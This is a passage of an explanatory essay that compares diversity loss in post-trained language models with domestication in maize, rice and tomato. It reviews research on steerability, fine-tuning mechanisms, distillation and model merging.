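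The base model usually argued for yes in some answers and no in others. The chat model more often presented both sides in each answer. A measure that compares whole answers would show this as a loss of variety, even though a user who reads only one answer sees more views from the chat model.

Lake and colleagues also checked whether useful content had disappeared. They compared each chat model answer with five base model answers. GPT-4 rated how helpful each base answer was and how much of it the chat answer covered. The base answers with the most content missing from the chat answer were mostly unhelpful. They conclude that the apparent loss is largely explained by quality control and by combining information into longer answers.

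That conclusion is convincing for common views on factual or practical questions but weaker for rare ones, because an alternative with a 5% probability is missing from five answers about 77% of the time. The judge was itself a post-trained model, which may rate unusual content as unhelpful. Some alternatives also cannot fit in the same answer. Advice on managing time can include six methods, but a short story usually has one ending, so a model that always writes happy endings leaves out the sad ones. A user who wants a range of endings has to ask for several stories.

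### Hidden variation in teosinte

A teosinte population can also contain variety that does not show. Doebley (2004), in *The Genetics of Maize Evolution*, describes two traits that differ sharply between maize and its ancestor, teosinte. Teosinte ears carry their grain cases in two ranks, one on each side, and each case holds a single grain. Maize ears have four or more ranks, with grains in pairs. Brown, Upadyayula and colleagues (2011), in *Distinct Genetic Architectures for Male and Female Inflorescence Traits of Maize*, report that maize ears have from eight to more than 20 rows of grain. Someone who examined only teosinte ears might conclude that the plants had no genetic differences affecting these traits.

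Lauter and Doebley showed otherwise in *Genetic variation for phenotypically invariant traits detected in teosinte* (2002). According to Doebley's summary, they studied teosinte alleles in plants that also carried maize DNA, and detected genetic variation from teosinte for traits that do not vary in teosinte itself.

To see how a cross can expose such differences, suppose that many genes add to a score, and that an ear grows extra ranks only if the score reaches 10. Teosinte plants score between 2 and 5, so all of them have two ranks. If a cross with maize adds 6, the offspring score between 8 and 11. Only some of them have extra ranks, and the difference comes from teosinte alleles that had no visible effect before. Farmers could not have selected such alleles while their effects were hidden, but drift could still have removed them.

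Real genes can interact in less regular ways. Doebley's laboratory moved maize's version of a region on chromosome 3 into teosinte, and the plants still looked like ordinary teosinte. When the researchers also added maize's version of a region on chromosome 1, the chromosome 3 region had a large effect, and the plants took a form not found in teosinte.

A direct prompt resembles the pure teosinte background, in which differences exist but have no visible effect. Verbalized sampling changes the context and makes differences visible. In both cases, uniform results under one set of conditions are weak evidence that no other variation exists. But teosinte is the wild ancestor, so the experiment shows that variation can be hidden, not that domestication hid it. The analogy is also limited because a cross adds new DNA, whereas a prompt doesn't change the weights.

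A new context can also produce forms that the ancestor never had, as it did in the plants with two maize regions. A story that appears only with verbalized sampling may therefore be a new combination rather than a recovered alternative. To tell which, we would have to compare it with the kinds of answers the base model gives, as with the variety that Olmo 3 Instruct regained.

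## Cultural values and weedy rice: what the return of a lost trait proves

In verbalized sampling, a user asks the model for several answers without specifying their content. The user can also request a particular view, such as advice that puts the family's wishes before the individual's. Steerability is how reliably a model adopts the requested perspective. A model that has only stopped offering a view unprompted should still give it on request, so failure suggests a deeper loss.

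Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, deliberately produced such failures and then reversed most of them with a little more training. It is harder to tell whether the extra training recovered an old ability or taught a new one. The same difficulty arises with weedy rice, some of which has regained a trait that its crop ancestors had lost, but not the gene variant that originally produced it.

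### Training a model toward one side

The questions came from CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday decisions with two possible actions each. GPT-4 wrote them and research students checked them. They cover six dimensions on which national cultures differ, according to the social psychologist Geert Hofstede. One dimension runs from collectivism to individualism, and another from comfort with uncertainty to a preference for clear structure. One question about uncertainty is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Neither answer is wrong, so a model that can give only one of them has lost a legitimate answer.

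For each dimension, Dierking and colleagues trained one copy of a model to choose the actions at one end and another to choose those at the other end, making 12 copies per model. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama-3.1. GPT-4.1 mini was already an assistant, so its results show only what further one-sided training removes, not the whole gap between a base model and an assistant. They kept all questions about work and family, and a third of the other questions, out of training and used them for testing.

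The three measures are default, steerability and recognition. The default is the share of questions on which the model prefers the trained side when the prompt mentions no perspective. For steerability, the prompt describes one side as a principle and tells the model to follow it, even against its own recommendation. A question counts as steerable only if the model follows the instruction for each side. For recognition, the prompt gives the same question and description but asks which action fits the description. The model must again be right for both sides.

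The table shows the averages for Llama-3.1 with SFT. The default starts at 50% because every question counts twice, once with each side as the trained one. The last column covers answers in the model's own words, which another model rated from 1 to 7, where 4 means balance and 7 means full agreement with the requested side.

| Llama-3.1 | Default on trained side | Steerability | Recognition | Following instructions in free text |
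|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% | 6.28 |
| After one-sided SFT | 100% | 0.9% | 11% | 5.85 |
| After retraining on recognition | 90% | 95% | 94% | 6.63 |

The effect extended to work and family questions, which the training had left out. On these, the default was 99% and steerability about 1%, so the model had learned to favor a value, not just particular answers.

### How the default and steerability come apart

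A model with a narrow default can still be steerable. With DPO, GPT-4.1 mini moved almost completely to the trained side at every KL penalty weight λ (the paper reports the inverse, β = 1/λ). At λ = 2, however, it could still be steered to serve a user who held the opposing view on more than 80% of questions, compared with fewer than 25% at λ = 0.05. This difference would not be visible from the default answers alone.

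Longer training also lowered steerability. Llama-3.1 received one update per training example, and its steerability fell from 88% to 27% after only 48 updates and to below 1% after 1,314. Forty-eight multiple-choice examples can easily change which answer a model gives, but they are unlikely to remove what it learned about collectivism from a vast amount of text.

With RLHF, the default rose from 52% at λ = 0.2 to 92% at λ = 0.001. Dierking and colleagues also trained reward models on preference labels that were split between the two sides. With a 75 to 25 split, the default at λ = 0.001 still reached 93%, about the same as with unanimous labels. With a 55 to 45 split, it reached 70%. The reweighting formula predicts the 75 to 25 result because those reward models scored the majority's answer higher on almost every question.

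Steerability declined more slowly in free-text answers than in multiple-choice ones. When told to argue for the opposing side, Llama-3.1 scored 6.28 before training, 5.94 after 48 updates and 4.89 after 1,314. By then it picked the trained option on almost every multiple-choice question, whichever side it was told to take, but its free-text answers still leaned toward the opposing view when it was told to argue for it. GPT-4.1 mini's free-text steerability stayed high until it fell at the last two SFT checkpoints. The multiple-choice scores therefore overstate how much of the opposing view the models had lost.

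The RLHF results fit less well with the idea that more pressure means less steerability. In free text, the models with a strong penalty were harder to steer (4.31 at λ = 0.1) than those with a weak one (5.38 at λ = 0.001). The RLHF models' multiple-choice scores are also less reliable, because at λ = 0.1 the models put only 13% of their probability on the two answer letters. Dierking and colleagues ran each setting once, so some of the differences between neighboring settings may be due to chance.

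### "Can't" and "won't"

A model can fail to take the opposing side because it cannot identify which action fits that side, which Dierking and colleagues call a "can't" failure. It may also identify that action and still choose the other one, a "won't" failure. The recognition test distinguishes the two because its prompt differs from the steering prompt only in the task.

Most failures were "can't" failures. After SFT, Llama-3.1 failed the steering test on 99.1% of questions and passed the recognition test on only 11%, so at most about one failure in nine could have been a "won't" failure. Recognition and steerability also tended to fall together across training.

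But "can't" may be too strong. The trained models chose the individualist action on nearly every unseen question. To do that, they had to distinguish it from the collectivist one, either by its meaning or by some feature of the wording that goes with it, so their weights still separated the two sides. But they had lost the ability to use that distinction when a prompt asked for the opposing side.

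The recognition score supports this reading. A model that guessed at random, separately for each side, would get both right on a quarter of the questions. Llama-3.1 did so on 11%. We would expect a score well below chance from a model that gives its preferred action whichever side it is asked about, because it would always get one side right and the other wrong.

A model can also fail the recognition test and still know enough to follow an instruction. Before training, Llama-3.1 was steerable on 88% of questions but passed the recognition test on only 76%, so it must have followed both instructions on at least half of the questions where it failed to recognize the matching actions.

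### Retraining on recognition

Dierking and colleagues then trained the final SFT versions of Llama-3.1 on recognition questions alone, with correct answers for both sides. After a small number of updates, recognition and steerability both exceeded 90% on unseen questions. In ten of the 12 copies, the default stayed on the side set by the earlier training for at least 92% of questions, but in one copy it did so for only 35%.

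The retraining included no instructions to take a side, so steerability improved without direct practice. But the researchers caution that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording. Some of the improvement may come from transfer between two closely related tasks rather than from a recovered understanding of the opposing view. Only 87% of the retrained models' free-text answers were valid on average, and only 21% were in one copy. The score of 6.63 excludes the invalid answers.

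Steerability may have returned because the old ability was intact and the retraining removed whatever blocked it. Or the model may have quickly learned a new way to match descriptions with actions, using the distinction still encoded in its weights. The retrained models passed the recognition test on 94% of questions, compared with 76% before any of this training, so the retraining did more than undo the damage.

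In a second experiment, Dierking and colleagues repeated the SFT with survey questions on which two groups of Americans hold opposing majority views. On 374 unseen political questions, the starting model scored only 13% on recognition and 46% on steerability. One-sided training lowered steerability to 31% but raised recognition to 33%, so the two measures do not always move together. Retraining then raised recognition to 64% and steerability to 66%, both far above the starting model's scores. The steerability gained beyond the original 46% cannot be a return to what the model did before. It may be newly learned, or it may come from knowledge that even the starting model had not shown when asked.

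### How weedy rice drops its seed

Wild rice, like other wild cereals, sheds its ripe seed. A seed falls when a thin band of cells at its base, called the abscission layer, breaks down. Nearly all cultivated rice carries a version of the gene *sh4* that differs from the wild version by one DNA letter and leaves this layer incomplete. Weedy rice grows in rice fields without being planted, and most of it sheds its seed as wild rice does.

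Every US weedy rice that researchers had examined by 2011 carried the crop version of *sh4*, according to Thurber, Hepler and Caicedo (2011), in *Timing is everything*. Weeds descended from crops should carry the wild version if they had recovered the ancestral trait itself. Under a microscope, the weeds also shed their seeds differently from wild rice. In wild rice, the layer where the seed detaches is still whole when the plant flowers and starts to break down about two weeks later. In all five seed-shedding weeds the team examined, it had already started to break down by flowering. Thurber and colleagues concluded that other genes, which they had not identified, probably restored seed shedding by changing when the layer breaks down.

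The same thing has happened in Colombia. Hoyos, Plaza and colleagues (2020), in *Something old, something new*, sequenced part of *sh4* in 69 weeds from the country and found the crop version in all of them. Yet the seeds of Colombian weeds came off with an average pull of 4.6 grams, compared with 25.5 grams for Colombian commercial varieties.

Some weedy rice in South Asia descends from wild rice and some from *aus* or *indica*, two groups of cultivated varieties, so weeds of the two origins can be compared directly. The table shows results from *The Role of Standing Variation in the Evolution of Weedines Traits* (Huang, Kelly and colleagues, 2018). The pull measurements used five to eight samples per group.

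| South Asian rice | Version of *sh4* | Average pull to detach a seed |
|---|---|---|
| Wild rice | Almost all wild | 2.5 g |
| Weeds descended from wild rice | Wild | 8.4 g |
| Weeds descended from *aus* | Almost all crop | 2.1 g |
| *Aus* varieties | Mostly crop | 25.6 g |
| Weeds descended from *indica* | Almost all crop | 17.5 g |
| *Indica* varieties | Mostly crop | 36.0 g |

The weeds descended from *aus* lack the wild allele, yet they shed their seed as easily as wild rice. Someone who measured only the pull needed to detach a seed would have no reason to suspect this. The weeds descended from wild rice never lost that allele, so their seed shedding is not a recovery.

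Grain color shows that a trait can also return through the original allele. Wild rice has red grains, and most cultivated rice has white ones because a gene called *Rc* is damaged. All 15 of the *aus*-descended weeds that Huang and colleagues sampled had red grains and an undamaged *Rc*. About a third of the *aus* varieties in the study still had the undamaged version, so the weeds could have inherited it. The allele had become less common in the crop and then became common again in the weeds. This is the closest match in rice to an alternative that post-training has suppressed.

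A second mutation can also restore a damaged gene's function. Hoyos and colleagues looked in Colombia for two such mutations, reported by other researchers, that restore the red color even though the original damage to *Rc* remains. They found neither, but seven Colombian weeds had red grains despite a damaged *Rc*, so other genes were probably responsible for their color.

A returning trait also doesn't bring back the variety that surrounded it. Zhu, Fang and colleagues (2021), in *Key Roles of De-Domestication and Novel Mutation in Origin and Diversification*, counted the haplotypes of *sh4* and the DNA next to it in samples from around the world. They found 103 haplotypes in 166 sequences from wild rice, six in 203 from cultivated rice, and nine in 228 from weeds. All three groups shared two haplotypes, which accounted for 85% of the weedy samples. None of the other 101 wild haplotypes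 appeared in the weeds, although the weedy sample was the largest.

Three of the weedy haplotypes were closely related to wild ones and came from India, Malaysia and Thailand, where wild rice grows. Those weeds may descend from wild rice and have kept its DNA, or they may descend from crops that regained it by crossing with wild plants. We can't tell which from the haplotypes alone. Gering, Incorvaia and colleagues (2019), in *Getting Back to Nature*, reviewed many plants and animals that have gone wild again and concluded that the process is "not a mere reversal of domestication."

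For models, as for rice, whether the original mechanism has come back is a separate question from whether the trait was easier to regain than to acquire from nothing. The original mechanism has not come back in US and Colombian weedy rice, which still lacks the wild *sh4* allele. But seed shedding was probably easier to regain, because the crop had kept much of what a plant needs to shed its seed. Two of the cultivated varieties that Thurber and colleagues examined had faint traces of an abscission layer at flowering. One weed that held on to its seed formed a complete layer a week after flowering, though the layer had not begun to break down. A change in timing could make a plant like that shed its seed, while a plant without any such layer would need far more changes.

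Whether a behavior was suppressed depends only on the second question, so it can count as suppressed even if it returns through a new mechanism. Retraining may have given Dierking and colleagues' models a new way to follow instructions, but the opposing view could still have been suppressed rather than erased.

### Evidence from inside models

Researchers can look for the original mechanism more directly in a model than in a plant. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) did so in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, using small models whose abilities they knew exactly because they had built the abilities in or trained the models from scratch.

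In one experiment, researchers took a model that could count how often a certain letter appeared in a string and trained it to count a different letter. In some of the training data, the two counts always differed by the same amount. If every string had exactly two more b's than a's, for example, a model that could already count a's could give the right answer by counting them and adding two. Such a model would appear to have replaced its old skill with a new one, but it would still depend on the old skill and would fail on strings where the difference is not two.

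Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper. They found that it often occupied only a small part of the network. When they pruned a few weights or neurons, removing them from the calculation, the model went back to its old task and stopped doing the new one.

Recovering a skill by removing neurons is stronger evidence that the skill was suppressed than recovering it by retraining, because training examples could have taught it anew. The choice of which neurons to remove carries a little information, but removing them cannot teach a model to count, since a list of a few neurons, viewed as a program, is much too short to contain that skill.

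Jain and colleagues also revived old abilities with a few steps of training on some of the pretraining data, and they found supporting evidence in language models trained on simple children's stories. They conclude that fine-tuning rarely alters the underlying abilities, but that may not hold for a modern assistant. Their models were small, and they used a low learning rate, so each training step changed the weights only slightly. Wrappers also appeared when an old skill was useful for the new task. Post-training on millions of examples could more easily overwrite skills that are no longer useful.

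Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, found a case that looks more like weedy rice. They changed the weights of five assistants so that their summaries became shorter. To do this, they identified a direction d in the models' internal activity that distinguishes brief answers from long ones, and strengthened it in the relevant weight matrices:

W′ = W + a · d dᵀW

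Here W is the original matrix, dᵀW is the part of W that writes along direction d, and a sets how much stronger that part becomes. The edit shortened the average summary from 107.8 tokens to 60.7.

The researchers then fine-tuned the edited models on a general collection of example answers. In three of the five models, summaries stayed short or got even shorter. In SOLAR-10.7B, the edit had cut summary length from 126.5 tokens to 72.1, but fine-tuning raised it to 128.2, slightly above the original length.

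The obvious explanation would be that fine-tuning had removed the edit. To check, Glass and colleagues compared the edit E = W′ − W with the change U that fine-tuning made to the weights:

share of the edit reversed = −⟨U, E⟩ / ‖E‖²

Here ⟨U, E⟩ is the sum of the two changes multiplied entry by entry, and ‖E‖² is the same sum for E with itself. If fine-tuning had undone the edit exactly, U would equal −E and the share would be 100%. Across the 20 runs, which included edits for another behavior and a second training method, the share never exceeded 0.79%. SOLAR's summaries had returned to their old length even though the edit was almost entirely in place, much as US weedy rice sheds its seed while still carrying the crop version of *sh4*.

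Glass and colleagues suggest that the model's computation bypassed the edit. They did not trace how, so the bypass could use older parts of the network or something new. SOLAR might also have learned from the fine-tuning examples to write summaries of about that length, without restoring anything. Answer length is a simple trait that many different changes could affect, so it is easy to regain. Its return is therefore weak evidence about what happens to a rare style of story or a whole cultural perspective.

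The two studies also show the limits of inspecting weights. Jain and colleagues showed that an old skill had survived, because removing something was enough to bring it back. Glass and colleagues showed that a behavior can return while the weights look almost as altered as before. A change in the weights that looks permanent is therefore weak evidence that a behavior is gone, and the change may remain even if the behavior returns.

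### Measuring the head start

The relearning test, with its matched model that never had the alternative, would decide such cases. One can express its result as the share of the training that the head start saves:

saving = 1 − n/n₀

Here n is the number of examples the post-trained model needs to reach a target, and n₀ is the number the comparison model needs. In the earlier example, where n is 50 and n₀ is 5,000, the saving is 99%. Erasure would mean a saving of zero. Values in between are possible and may be common, because a model can lose part of what it needs for a behavior and keep the rest.

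Dierking and colleagues measured how quickly steerability returned but had no such comparison model. The speed is hard to interpret without one, because a few hundred recognition questions may be enough to teach the task to any competent model.

The comparison is practical with small models. A researcher could pretrain two copies of a model on the same stories, except that one copy's data would contain no sad endings. Both copies would then go through the same post-training, which favors happy endings, and the same retraining on sad ones. Both need the post-training because it can change how quickly a model learns anything, so if only one copy had gone through it, a difference in retraining speed might have nothing to do with sad endings. The test prompts should also differ from the retraining prompts, so that a model cannot reach the target by memorizing a few plots.

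Sad endings are hard to remove completely from the pretraining data, because film reviews may describe them and news reports may themselves end sadly. If the comparison model picks up the idea from such texts, it will learn to write sad endings faster than a model that had never encountered them. The saving will then look smaller than it should, and a suppressed alternative may appear to be erased.

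For the cultural-value models, a simpler experiment could rule out the explanation that retraining taught them the lost values anew. Dierking and colleagues retrained each model with questions from the same dimension on which they had narrowed it. They could instead retrain a model that no longer follows instructions to favor the group over the individual, using only questions about planning and uncertainty. Those questions would teach it to match actions with descriptions without covering collectivism. If it then followed collectivist instructions again, its knowledge of collectivism must have been in the weights before the retraining. A failure would be harder to interpret, since the model might still know the view but need practice connecting it with the prompt.

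### Distillation and true erasure

All the models discussed so far kept their weights from one stage to the next, which is the main reason to expect a head start. Distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's output, can break this continuity. If the student starts with random weights and sees no other text, everything it learns about stories has to come from the teacher's answers.

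Suppose the teacher is an assistant whose stories end sadly 0.29% of the time, as in the earlier example with λ = 0.2. A batch of 100 stories would contain no sad ending about 75% of the time, and a batch of 1,000 about 5% of the time. A batch of 10,000 would contain 29 on average. What the student inherits therefore depends on the sample size, just as what a new crop inherits depends on the number of founding plants. An alternative that was only suppressed in the teacher could be missing from the student.

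A student model distilled only from finished texts is more likely to lose rare alternatives than one that also learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token. If the teacher gives a sad turn a 2.5% chance at the decisive moment of each story, the second student receives that information every time, even if no story ever takes the turn. Finished texts carry much less of this information, especially if the sampling settings cut off unlikely tokens.

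Many models that learn from teachers have already been pretrained. Olmo 3 Think, for example, began as a pretrained base model, so much of what it needed to produce kinds of answers that its two teachers never gave may have stayed in its weights. Such training does not necessarily erase behavioral variety, even if it is called distillation.

Even a student with random starting weights might have some head start in relearning a missing alternative, such as sad endings. Stories with happy endings also contain illness, quarrels and disappointment, and a student that can write about these has some of what it needs for a sad ending. US weedy rice descends from crops and grows where its wild ancestor does not, yet it sheds its seed, because the crop had kept most of what shedding requires. To find out whether a student has lost an alternative, researchers would have to retrain it alongside a second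 student whose teacher never had that alternative.

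## Wild tomato genes and merged models: bringing variety back from the ancestor

A trait or behavior that no longer appears in a crop or a tuned model may still be recoverable from an ancestor or close relative, if someone has kept one. Plant breeders do this by introgression, which moves a piece of a wild plant's genome into the crop through repeated crosses. Researchers have tried something similar with language models by merging a tuned model with its base model or an earlier checkpoint, or by generating text with the tuned and base models together.

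### Cross, backcross, select

Suppose a wild tomato resists a disease and a commercial variety doesn't. A breeder crosses the two. Every plant in the next generation has one copy of each gene from the wild parent, called the donor, and one from the crop. The breeder then crosses these plants with the commercial variety again, which is called backcrossing, and keeps only the offspring that still carry the wild resistance gene. After several rounds, the breeder fertilizes a plant with its own pollen. About a quarter of its offspring have two copies of the resistance gene and will pass it on reliably.

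Backcrossing removes most of the other wild DNA. A plant with one donor copy at a locus (a position in the genome) passes it on half the time, and the commercial variety never supplies one. The chance that a locus unlinked to the chosen gene still has a donor copy after n backcrosses is therefore (1/2)ⁿ. After five backcrosses, this is 1/32, or about 3%. *Diamonds in the not-so-rough* (Flint-Garcia, Feldmann and colleagues, 2023) gives the same figure. Loci that still have a donor copy also have a crop copy, so donor DNA makes up only about 1.6% of the unlinked genome.

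Wild DNA near the chosen gene lasts much longer because it tends to be inherited with that gene, which is also why a selective sweep leaves a long uniform stretch. If recombination separates a neighboring gene from the chosen one with probability r in each generation, the neighbor has a (1 − r)ⁿ chance of still being attached after n backcrosses. After five backcrosses, that chance is 95% when r is 1% and 59% when r is 10%.

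Geneticists measure such distances in centimorgans. Two positions one centimorgan apart have about a 1% chance of being separated in each generation. After n backcrosses, the wild stretch on a long chromosome extends an average of 100/n centimorgans on each side of the gene, or 20 after five backcrosses. That stretch can contain hundreds of genes, and the harm from unwanted ones is called linkage drag. Breeders can shorten the stretch by testing DNA markers on both sides of the gene and choosing plants in which recombination happened close to it. Flint-Garcia and colleagues warn that this is so expensive that it is generally worthwhile only for alleles with large effects.

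### Three wild segments that raised tomato yield

In *Unused Natural Variation Can Lift Yield Barriers in Plant Breeding*, Gur and Zamir (2004) tested whether wild alleles could improve an already intensively bred crop. The alleles came from *Solanum pennellii*, a drought-tolerant wild tomato with green fruit and no commercial yield. They used 76 lines of M82, a processing tomato. Each line had a different segment of the wild genome and was otherwise nearly identical to M82, so any difference from M82 came from that segment. Together, the lines covered the whole wild genome.

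They chose three segments, from chromosomes 7, 8 and 9, that improved yield or sugar content, and used DNA markers to combine them in one line. Because processing tomatoes are made into ketchup and similar products, the researchers measured yield as sugar per square meter, calculated from the fruit's weight and dissolved solids content. The trials ran for three seasons in Israel, with 10 to 15 randomly arranged repetitions for each line. Half the fields had normal irrigation, and the other half received about a tenth as much water.

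Plants with one copy of each of the three wild segments produced 109% more sugar than M82 in the irrigated fields and 58% more in the dry ones. These gains were 81% and 70% of the sum of the segments' separate effects.

Two copies of the wild segments were much worse than one, because the segment from chromosome 8 carries a recessive gene that kills leaf tissue. In dry fields, the line with two copies of all three segments produced 36% less fruit than M82. To benefit fully, growers would need hybrid seed, made by crossing this line with one that has no wild segments.

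M82 was not the best variety on the market, so Gur and Zamir also crossed the new line with four other inbred tomatoes. The best hybrid outperformed BOS3155, then California's leading processing variety, producing 67% more sugar with irrigation and 58% more without. The wild segments added about as much in all four crosses as they had in M82. Gur and Zamir infer that cultivated tomatoes have no similar alleles, but they tested only five lines of processing tomato, a small sample of the crop.

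### Blight resistance with harmful neighbors

The disease late blight causes heavy losses in tomatoes and potatoes. The wild tomato *Solanum habrochaites* resists it, and breeders moved part of its chromosome 5 into cultivated tomato. After six backcrosses, the wild stretch was still at least 12.3 centimorgans long. In *Linkage Relationships Among Multiple QTL for Horticultural Traits and Late Blight*, Haggard, Johnson and St. Clair (2013) examined which other traits had come with the resistance.

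The researchers screened 1,589 plants to find those in which recombination had shortened the stretch of wild DNA. They grew 58 of the resulting lines in California in 2009, and 41 of them again in 2010. Lines with wild DNA at one end of the stretch ripened later, yielded less and had smaller fruit. This end accounted for 49% to 65% of the variation in yield, depending on the field and year.

Some of this may not be linkage drag. Late-ripening plants also suffered less from blight, perhaps because they were still growing vigorously when the disease arrived, while earlier plants were already setting fruit and more vulnerable. If a single gene delays ripening and thereby protects the plant, crossing cannot separate the two effects.

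However, the stretch carried more resistance further along, and some lines kept this resistance without the most harmful end of the stretch. One of these lines had significantly better leaf resistance than a commercial variety at both blight sites in 2010 and did not ripen significantly later. Wild DNA in this part of the stretch also raised the fruit's sugar content, so the DNA near a chosen gene is not always harmful.

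### Wild alleles already in the crop

Flint-Garcia and colleagues argue that breeders should look for wild alleles in landraces before turning to the wild plant. Most food crops still cross with wild relatives somewhere in their range, so the landraces in seed banks probably already contain many wild alleles. Much of this crossing happened many generations ago in large populations, so there has been time for recombination to separate useful alleles from harmful ones nearby and for farmers to weed out plants that grew badly. In one maize study they cite, most wild segments were small, often containing only one gene.

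Labate and Robertson (2012), in *Evidence of cryptic introgression in tomato*, found such alleles by comparing cultivated tomatoes with wild species at 47 DNA markers. At nine markers, some cultivated tomatoes had alleles that appeared to come from wild species. Four of these markers were on chromosome 9, where breeders had introduced several disease-resistance genes, so the wild alleles there are probably linkage drag. The alleles at the other five probably came from natural crosses with *Solanum pimpinellifolium*, tomato's closest wild relative. Labate and Robertson already suspected these nine markers, so nine out of 47 overstates how common such alleles are. In earlier surveys, they had found signs of wild alleles at 5% to 10% of markers.

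Landraces are less likely to contain alleles from distant relatives. At these markers, the species that supplied the yield segments and the blight resistance differ from an old cultivated tomato about ten times as much as *S. pimpinellifolium* does. Breeders may still have to cross with those species directly.

It also makes sense to look for missing variety in the tuned model before returning to its base model. A prompting method such as verbalized sampling takes little effort, and any alternative it recovers comes from a model that already follows instructions.

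### Averaging two sets of weights

The simplest way to merge two models is to average their weights one by one:

θ_merged = (1 − s) · θ_base + s · θ_tuned

Here θ stands for all of a model's weights, and s is the tuned model's share. If a weight is 0.2 in the base model and 0.6 in the tuned one, it becomes 0.4 when s is 0.5. Merging requires no training, but the two models must have the same structure. Merging probably works because the tuned model started from the base model, so corresponding weights still have similar functions.

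Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, did not use a base model but averaged two checkpoints from the same SFT run:

w_merged = ½ · w_early + ½ · w_late

They trained models with 0.5 and 2 billion weights for ten passes over 30,000 math problems, and saved the early checkpoint after the first pass. Longer training kept raising first-attempt accuracy. But pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, peaked early for larger k and then fell. At some mixing ratios, the merged model beat the late checkpoint on first attempts and the early one on pass@k. On MATH500, it scored 5% to 7% better than the late checkpoint when a reward model or a vote chose among several answers. Raising the late checkpoint's temperature also made its answers more varied but lowered accuracy.

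Taking half the answers from each checkpoint could not have produced this result, because it would put first-attempt accuracy halfway between the two. Averaging the weights must produce behavior that neither checkpoint has, much as crossing two tomatoes can produce a hybrid that outyields both. So a merged model's variety may be partly new rather than recovered from the earlier model.

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, merged tuned models with their base models and measured both accuracy and calibration. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are correct. The calibration error is the average gap between probability and accuracy. Post-training made this error several times larger in most of the models they tested. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the average confidence of the Gemma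 3 models rose from around 40% to over 90%, with little change in accuracy. This overconfidence is related to lost variety, because the tuned model gives almost no probability to answers that were plausible under the base model.

The table shows results for the Gemma 3 model with 12 billion weights. MMLU-Pro is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, and IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions. The merges follow an arc between the two sets of weights, but merges along a straight line gave almost the same results.

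| Tuned model's share s | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Calibration error on MMLU-Pro | IFEval | Hard math problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 42.4% | 0.02 | 19.4% | 16.3% |
| 0.4 | 44.3% | 0.22 | 40.7% | 38.8% |
| 0.7 | 43.2% | 0.35 | 55.5% | 48.5% |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.43 | 76.2% | 55.1% |
| 1 (tuned model) | 39.8% | 0.53 | 77.1% | 55.8% |

At s = 0.4, the merged model answers more MMLU-Pro questions correctly than either parent, and its calibration error is less than half the tuned model's. Hu and colleagues conclude that merging can produce models that are both more capable and more reliable. This holds on MMLU-Pro, but the same merge loses nearly half of the tuned model's score on IFEval and almost a third on hard math. At s = 0.9, the merged model keeps nearly all of the tuned model's score on both, but removes only about a fifth of the calibration error that post-training added.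 The researchers also chose the best of nine settings on the same questions they used to compare the models, which slightly favors the merged ones.

Two other tests come closer to measuring behavioral variety. SimBench measures how well a model predicts the spread of people's answers in surveys and behavioral experiments. The best merged model scored 20.4, compared with 7.7 for the base model and 18.2 for the tuned one. On open-ended prompts, some merged models gave useful answers that were more varied than the tuned model's.

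### Taking some layers from each model

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which works on the output of the one below it. Merging by layers takes whole layers from each model without changing their weights. If both models have L layers, and Tⱼ and Bⱼ stand for layer j of the tuned model and the base model, then splitting at layer i gives

merged model = B_L ∘ … ∘ Bᵢ₊₁ ∘ Tᵢ ∘ … ∘ T₁

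where the layer on the far right acts first.

In *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026) tried every possible split in LLaMA 2 (32 layers) and Qwen 2.5 (28 layers), each with about 7 billion weights. They took the upper layers from the base model because they expected variety in meaning to depend mainly on those layers, and variety in wording on the lower ones. Each merged model wrote ten answers to each of 500 inputs for four tasks: translation, summarization, stories and dialogue.

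Almost all the merged models had higher semantic diversity than the tuned model, and diversity generally increased with the number of layers taken from the base model. For LLaMA 2 stories, 25 of the 31 splits gave more varied wording than either parent, but only two did for dialogue. For Qwen 2.5 stories, some splits near the middle also gave higher semantic diversity than the base model.

The extra variety in stories could be partly incoherence. The base model's upper layers receive input from tuned layers they were never trained with, and incoherent stories may well differ from one another more than good ones do. Sumita and colleagues measured quality only for translation and summarization, where they had reference texts. In LLaMA 2, quality on those tasks generally improved as more layers came from the tuned model. In Qwen 2.5, every merged model scored higher than the tuned model, but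 the tuned model scored lower than its base model, probably because the researchers left out the chat template.

They also compared the merged models with both parents at different temperatures. In both model families, merging gave a better balance between varied wording and quality. It also gave a better balance between varied meaning and quality in LLaMA 2, but in Qwen 2.5 it did no better than changing the base model's temperature.

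When the researchers put the base model's layers at the bottom instead, wording was less varied at most splits, and sometimes less varied than in the tuned model. This fits their idea that lower and upper layers affect variety differently, but it does not show what any single layer does.

### Choosing a model for each token

BACo, a method proposed by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, leaves both models unchanged and uses a small program, called a router, to choose between them at each token:

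P(yₜ) = wₜ · P_base(yₜ) + (1 − wₜ) · P_tuned(yₜ), with wₜ equal to 0 or 1

Both probabilities depend on the prompt and the text so far. Under one rule, wₜ is 1 when the base model's most likely token has a probability below a threshold γ. A low probability suggests that the text could continue in several ways. Raising γ makes the base model write more of the text. Another rule has the tuned model write function words such as "and" or "if". The router switches models only between words.

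Suppose a user asks where to go in the United States this summer, and γ is 0.3. After "You could visit", the base model's most likely next word has a probability of 0.15, which is below γ, so the base model chooses the destination, say Maine. After "Maine is known", the base model gives "for" a probability of 0.9, so the tuned model writes the next word.

In a preliminary test on Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, the base model gave an average of 8.1 distinct answers out of ten to an open-ended request, while the tuned model gave 2.6. But the tuned model's answers scored higher on a reward model, averaging 7.62 compared with 1.28 for the base model's.

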